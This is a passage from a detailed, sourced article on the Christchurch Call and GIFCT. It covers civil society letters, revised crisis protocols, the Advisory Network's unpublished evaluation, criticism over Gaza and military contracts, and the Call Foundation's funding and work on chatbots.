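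In July, 16 organisations wrote to Nicholas Rasmussen, GIFCT's new executive director and a former US government official. They asked for a meeting and complained that a private reply in April had not dealt with their concerns. They also questioned him about encryption, which he had described as a danger to national security but which human rights defenders rely on for their safety. Some of the organisations still planned to join GIFCT's working groups because they thought GIFCT was becoming too important to ignore.

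Kayyali did not sign either letter. All the signatories were organisations, including Kayyali's employer, WITNESS, which signed both. Rights and Security International's *RSI Joins Human Rights NGOs in Coalition Letter to Global Internet Forum* (2020) credits the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, with organising the July letter. Neither letter identifies Kayyali as a drafter, although the first cites their 2019 speech and a later article of theirs to support its call for transparency.

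WITNESS's (2020) commentary on the July letter repeats the "window-dressing" warning that Kayyali gave in Human Rights Watch's report. But the phrase also appears in the February letter, so it is not reliable evidence of authorship.

GIFCT later published a human rights assessment by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. This met one of the letter's demands, though the assessment examined GIFCT's procedures and did not audit the content behind its hashes. It recommended defining extremist content by behaviour as well as by group. Rasmussen (2021) replied in *HRIA Response Letter*, acknowledging bias in the counterterrorism field and saying that GIFCT was reviewing the categories in its database.

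In the third appeal, on 2 November 2020, members of the Advisory Network called on EU governments and the European Commission to uphold their commitments under the Call as they prepared new measures on terrorist content. A regulation was then close to agreement, and Access Now had criticised it in March for relying on automated tools without enough safeguards. The notice on Access Now's *Christchurch Call* page attributes the appeal to "members" of the network without naming them, so it does not establish whether Kayyali signed or drafted the appeal.

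Kayyali discussed the Call as co-chair in a Lawfare interview, which Lawfare's *The Christchurch Call, Two Years On* (2021) dates to 20 May 2021. The episode page by Patja and colleagues lists the questions, which covered what it had been like to speak for civil society, what to make of the United States joining, and the risks of removing too much in the name of fighting terrorism. The page gives no transcript or summary of the answers, so it does not show Kayyali's position on any of these subjects.

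### Revisions and recent activations

The EU has revised its protocol twice since the 2022 comparison. In 2023 it simplified the criteria for activation and clarified how the voluntary protocol fits with the binding regulation on terrorist content. In March 2026 ministers endorsed a replacement, the EU Online Crisis Response Framework, which puts more emphasis on protecting victims, according to the European Commission's *10th EU Internet Forum Ministerial Meeting* (2026). The framework also lets national police forces send early warnings to companies and other members of the EU Internet Forum, according to the Government of Ireland's *EU Internet Forum in Brussels* (2026). Earlier warnings give companies more time to prepare, but they also increase the informal contact that critics distrust.

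Britain is putting crisis response into formal regulation. In June 2026 its communications regulator, Ofcom, set out crisis measures for its codes of practice on illegal content and protecting children, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted statement on crisis protocol measures* (2026). The public can at least examine and challenge the text of formal rules.

GIFCT replaced its old categories in September 2025. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers footage and other material that an attacker produced (GIFCT, 2025). A Digital Footprint Incident applies when the attacker had a significant online presence but produced no media as part of the attack. An Incident Advisory is for unclear or longer-running events. The Digital Footprint category goes well beyond the attack videos that the original protocol was designed for, which makes Badii's warning about profiling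 more relevant.

Activations have also become much more common. The 2022 comparison counted only three uses of GIFCT's highest-level protocol and described their rarity as a good thing. GIFCT lists 28 activations of all kinds in 2026 up to 10 November, ten of them Perpetrator Content Incidents. It activated the two older categories that involved hash sharing only 11 times between the Halle attack and their retirement in 2025. The categories are not identical, and there may have been more attacks with footage. Even so, GIFCT now declares a Perpetrator Content Incident about once a month, so the procedure is hard to describe as exceptional.

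One of the ten followed an attack on a mosque in San Diego on 18 May 2026, in which two teenage gunmen killed three men and then themselves, DW (2026) reported. GIFCT was already sharing information with its members when it formally activated the procedure the next morning. It alerted the US government and its own advisory committee, and ended the activation after just under two days. GIFCT (2026) reported that members had added about 110 visually distinct items to the hash database and had found the content "shared in a range of contexts". It did not say how many posts members removed in each context or how many they later restored.

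## Holding signatories to their commitments, from the 2023 evaluation to Gaza

The Call has no procedure for deciding whether signatories have kept their promises, so in May 2022 the Advisory Network began to check for itself. It assessed ten signatories but, after objections, published only a summary and kept its individual reports private. In October 2024 the network criticised signatories again, this time over the war in Gaza, and Kayyali published a separate, more pointed article.

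### The pilot evaluation

New Zealand and France, the Call's founders, had asked a year and a half after the launch how signatories were carrying out the commitments, and summarised the answers in *Christchurch Call community consultation*. The network's evaluation was the Call's first independent one. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which housed the Call's secretariat, later confirmed that the network had designed and done the work on its own initiative and with its own resources.

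The department was replying to an official information request, according to *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports* (Crump, 2024). The department listed six governments (Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) and four companies (Google, including YouTube, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter). The network chose this sample selectively, so the results are weak evidence about the dozens of other signatories.

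The evaluators sent surveys to the ten signatories and did their own desk research. The Christchurch Call Advisory Network eventually published a 20-page summary, *Christchurch Call evaluation report November 2023* (2023). According to the summary, the evaluators wanted to know how the commitments had shaped each signatory's approach to terrorist and violent extremist content, and whether that approach respected human rights. They also examined how signatories worked with the rest of the Call's community on policy.

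Their main finding was that it was "much harder to find evidence" of action than of declared intentions. Signatories that had done relevant work had rarely labelled it as a response to the Call. The network concluded that this made the Call's impact difficult to measure and raised questions about how consistent it was.

The signatories may still have acted. A company might have improved its moderation because of a new law, pressure from advertisers or its own embarrassment after Christchurch, and a survey would struggle to separate these causes. Howell (2024) made a similar point more harshly in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, noting that the Call promoted a tool Google had developed for smaller platforms. Howell thought the tool would very probably have appeared anyway.

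Defenders of the Call pointed to faster video removal. In Newstalk ZB's *Christchurch Call achievements defended but tech experts question its future* (2024), Abdur Razzuq of New Zealand's Federation of Islamic Associations said that the Christchurch video had taken "quite a while" to come down, while the video of the 2022 shooting in Buffalo, New York, took two minutes. The comparison suggests that platforms had become faster, but it doesn't establish that the Call was the cause.

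Only one finding about a particular government has become public. Milton Mueller, founder of the Internet Governance Project and one of the network's reviewers, said in Newstalk ZB's *'We weren't encouraged to criticise'* (2024) that India "didn't seem to have much of an official commitment" to the Call, and that the reviewers had simply written this up.

### Two accounts of the unpublished reports

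When the Internet Governance Project left the network in November 2023, it said the finished reports had met significant pushback from governments and companies, with objections coming from more senior staff than those who had taken part in the evaluation. By its account, the network then heard that some countries would refuse to deal with it if it published the reports, and that relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". In response, a majority of members voted to "bury" the reports.

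The group blamed fellow members as well as governments. It said too many civil society organisations withheld criticism to keep their privileged access to policymakers. It still credited New Zealand and France with seeking civil society's advice in good faith.

The New Zealand government's account is milder but confirms much of this. The department told Crump that the secretariat had received objections, or copies of them, and had itself expressed concern that publication could undermine trust within the Call's community. A majority of the network's members then decided to publish "a fuller summary of key findings and recommendations". The department refused to release the objections because doing so could damage New Zealand's international relations.

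Both accounts include objections, official discouragement and a majority vote. The Internet Governance Project emphasises what the vote kept private, while the department emphasises what it released. The more serious difference is that only the Internet Governance Project reports a threat to stop engaging with the network. The withheld correspondence might show whether any government made that threat.

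Their dates also conflict. The department says the draft reports were shared in November 2023, but the Internet Governance Project's withdrawal took effect on 9 November, and its statement describes the vote as already over. For both accounts to be right, signatories would have had to receive the drafts, escalate them to senior staff and object, and the network would have had to consult and vote, all in little more than a week. More likely, the department gave the wrong month or was describing a later round of drafts, but no public document resolves the conflict.

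The network could publish without anyone's permission, but it risked losing access, which matters a great deal to a group whose only job is to give advice. Its survey method also depended on signatories' willingness to answer, so publishing the first set of reports might have made a second set impossible. These risks make the majority's decision understandable, but they also mean that a signatory could keep an unwelcome assessment from the public by threatening to withdraw.

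Kayyali was no longer co-chair. Neither account of the vote records how individual members voted, so neither is evidence of whether Kayyali supported publication.

Leaders at the Call's November 2023 summit endorsed work on a new way to evaluate progress, this time through a multistakeholder process. A spokesperson for the Call said in April 2024 that the work would draw on the network's pilot. Governments and companies may cooperate more readily with an evaluation they help to run, but they would also have more influence over its findings about them.

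### The network's statement and Kayyali's article on Gaza

The Call's leaders had already discussed the war in Gaza. According to Howell, their 2023 summit report covered ways to reduce tension and prevent hate and violence, including strategic communications and "positive interventions". These measures dealt with what people said and saw online. The network and Kayyali later focused on the signatories' own conduct.

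The network issued its statement on 4 October 2024, shortly before the first anniversary of Hamas's attack on Israel. In the opening, which CPN-PREV quotes, the network calls the attack terrorism and says that the war "continues to terrorize civilians". It objects to actions by the warring parties, governments, technology companies and others that are inconsistent with the Call. It also urges signatories to "take a stand" against such actions, which goes beyond keeping their own promises. The opening does not single out any company.

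Three days later, *Christchurch Call Signatories Must Live Up To Their Commitments to Human Rights* (Kayyali, 2024) named several signatories. Kayyali wrote in a personal capacity and stated that the article did not represent the network's collective views. It opens with the more than a thousand people Hamas killed and the 251 it took hostage, followed by the nearly 42,000 Palestinians killed since. Kayyali pointed out that the United States, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had joined the Call, though Israel, Hamas, Hezbollah and Lebanon had not.

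Kayyali first criticised Meta's moderation of posts in Arabic and posts about Palestine. They wrote that civil society groups, an independent human rights review and Meta's own employees had criticised it too. They suggested underinvestment in Arabic-language moderation and bias against Palestinians as possible causes. As in 2019, Kayyali connected wrongful removals to the loss of evidence. South Africa was pursuing a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) had requested warrants for Hamas leaders and for Israel's prime minister and defence minister. The ICC issued warrants for the two Israelis that November.

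Kayyali criticised platforms for leaving up harmful posts as well as for removing too much. The posts left up included antisemitic and Islamophobic content, and direct incitement to violence in the West Bank that civil society groups had reported. Kayyali added that Google News showed posts from X by the Israeli military and the Iranian government, some of them inflammatory. Kayyali gave no error rates for either kind of mistake, and the article relies on earlier investigations for its evidence.

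The second complaint was about companies doing business with Israel's military. Google and Amazon held a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to Israel's government and armed forces. Kayyali cited a Time report that Google had since contracted directly with the defence ministry, and wrote that Microsoft had supplied extensive storage. According to Kayyali, all three companies were still providing the military with AI services.

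Kayyali acknowledged that the companies played down Nimbus's military importance, but cited a Wired investigation that found many public documents and statements contradicting them. Google said publicly that the contract was not aimed at sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

In the most serious and least certain allegation, Kayyali cited reports that data from WhatsApp, which Meta owns, "may be feeding into" Lavender, an Israeli AI system that generates targets for assassination. A WhatsApp spokesperson denied it. Kayyali also cited six Israeli intelligence officers who had said that Lavender led to the deaths of thousands of women and children, but did not cite them on where the system's data came from.

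At least one of the business relationships has since changed. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers. Microsoft cited its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

Kayyali could be this specific partly because the article did not need a vote of the network or the signatories' cooperation, which the evaluation had needed. Without that cooperation, Kayyali had to rely on what journalists, employees and leaks had revealed. They wrote that with better transparency, the public might not have to learn about the companies' role from whistleblowers.

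### Whether the Call covers military contracts

Kayyali argued that both kinds of conduct breached the companies' commitments under the Call and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the Guiding Principles, a non-binding standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid contributing to abuses and try to prevent harm linked to their products through customers and other business partners. The principles clearly cover a cloud contract with an army at war, but whether a particular service contributed to a particular abuse depends on the facts.

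The Call readily covers the wrongful removal of posts, because its text requires action against terrorist content to respect human rights. It is harder to apply to military contracts, which are not action against terrorist content.

One of the joint promises gives Kayyali a better argument, although the article does not cite it. Governments and companies promise to respect human rights, including by avoiding direct or indirect contributions to human rights harm through "business activities". Taken literally, that phrase includes selling cloud services to an army, but the promise could also be read more narrowly as covering only business related to terrorist content, since that is the subject of the whole document.

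The literal reading is defensible, particularly because the wording resembles the Guiding Principles. But it would turn an agreement about online content into a general human rights code for some of the world's largest companies, and there is little sign that the signatories thought they were agreeing to one.

Kayyali acknowledged that the Call does not address state-sponsored terrorism or state-sponsored misinformation, and that the network's members do not always agree on how much content platforms should remove. They also argued that, separately from the Call, international law requires states to make sure companies based in their territory do not contribute to violations. That argument is the stronger basis for criticising the United States, whose arms supplies to Israel Kayyali also condemned.

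### From government secretariat to foundation

While the network was arguing about how to hold signatories to account, management of the Call was moving out of government. New Zealand had run its side through a unit in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, set up in early 2021 as a joint venture with the foreign ministry. At the November 2023 summit, leaders endorsed a plan for New Zealand and France to build a "resilient Secretariat", according to Newshub's *Christopher Luxon announces Christchurch Call Foundation* (2024). This led to the Christchurch Call Foundation, a charitable trust registered in New Zealand on 27 May 2024. Government funding ended on 30 June, and Ardern, who had been New Zealand's special envoy for the Call since 2023, became the foundation's unpaid patron.

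Christopher Luxon, who had become prime minister after Ardern's party lost the 2023 election, called donor funding the natural next step. In *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, Wolbers (2024) saw some truth in claims that the decision to end government funding was political, that technology companies had lost interest or that the Call had disappointed, but supported the decision. Wolbers argued that a non-profit would keep governments from dominating the Call and that New Zealand's taxpayers should not be the only ones paying for a global project. Wolbers also argued that companies would have more reason to take the Call seriously if they contributed money.

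That last argument is open to doubt. Wolbers, who used to work for Meta's Oversight Board, reported that Meta had given the board more than $280 million but had implemented only 71% of its recommendations. Company funding also creates a new risk, because a signatory that dislikes an evaluation could withhold its money as well as its cooperation.

The unpublished reports became part of the argument over public funding. In *Luxon Must Rule Out Taxpayer Funding For “fatally Compromised” Christchurch Call*, the Taxpayers’ Union, a campaign group, used the Internet Governance Project's words to oppose any further public money. It also claimed that the network had pressured its advisers to stifle critical reports, which reverses the original complaint that signatories and the secretariat had pressured the network.

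Farzaneh Badii (also spelled Badiei), the network's former co-chair, was more interested in who would control the foundation. *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community* (Badiei, 2024) argued that the Call should pass to the whole community of governments, companies and civil society, not merely from a government to a private body. In Badii's view, the foundation's rules should define what civil society does and commit the foundation to working with the Advisory Network. The community should also have at least some say in appointing the board, and should eventually nominate and elect its members.

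Badiei's model was ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Its bylaws specify what each group does, and the groups help choose its board. Badiei had taken part in ICANN's civil society group and wrote that others could easily have set the group's views aside if roles had not been clearly defined.

The comparison has limits, which Badiei partly acknowledged by calling the two organisations very different. ICANN makes policy for a system that everyone with a website depends on, so a seat on its board carries power. The Call's foundation cannot make a signatory do anything, so elected seats would give civil society influence over the foundation's priorities and budget, but not over India's laws or Meta's moderation.

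A formal commitment to work with the network might have helped more in 2023. With one in place, the secretariat could not have treated critical advice as a reason to keep its distance, though individual governments still could have. The article does not mention the evaluation, so this is not Badiei's argument.

No known record shows the foundation adopting elected seats or a defined role for civil society, though its internal rules may include something similar. The Charities Register entry *The Christchurch Call Foundation* restricts details of the foundation's officers, so the public cannot use it to find out who sits on the board.

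### Funding and work since 2024

The foundation's first accounts were healthy, although some commentators had doubted that the Call could survive without taxpayers' money. The foundation received NZ$3.72 million in the year to March 2025 and spent NZ$2.25 million. Carnegie Corporation, a US philanthropic foundation, made a 12-month grant in December 2024 to support the launch and a 24-month grant in March 2026 to expand the work, according to Carnegie Corporation's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*.

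The foundation's first public test came in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checkers with notes written by users and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. In The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg’s big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2025), the foundation's chief executive, Paul Ash, said he was confident that Meta remained committed. Meta had not changed its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, which he regarded as the core of the Call's work. He accepted that the new rules might encourage extremists to test the limits. He also said that the Christchurch video had appeared somewhat more often on X after the company cut its moderation staff, but that X removed it when the foundation contacted the company.

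Ash's distinction follows the Call's text, which targets terrorist and violent extremist content, not falsehoods or insults in general. But it addresses only one of the two main worries about Meta. Critics such as Kayyali also object that companies wrongly remove material as terrorist content, and an unchanged policy does not correct those mistakes.

The foundation has since turned to AI chatbots, whose makers include the signatories OpenAI and Anthropic. Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reported that ThroughLine, a company that directs chatbot users in crisis to human support, was in talks with the Call as it explored extending its service to violent extremism. A foundation adviser is also involved in a benchmark for how chatbots handle conversations about violent extremism. Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely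 Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes the benchmark as still in development. If its developers publish results for named products, outsiders could compare some signatories without relying on surveys that companies can decline to answer.
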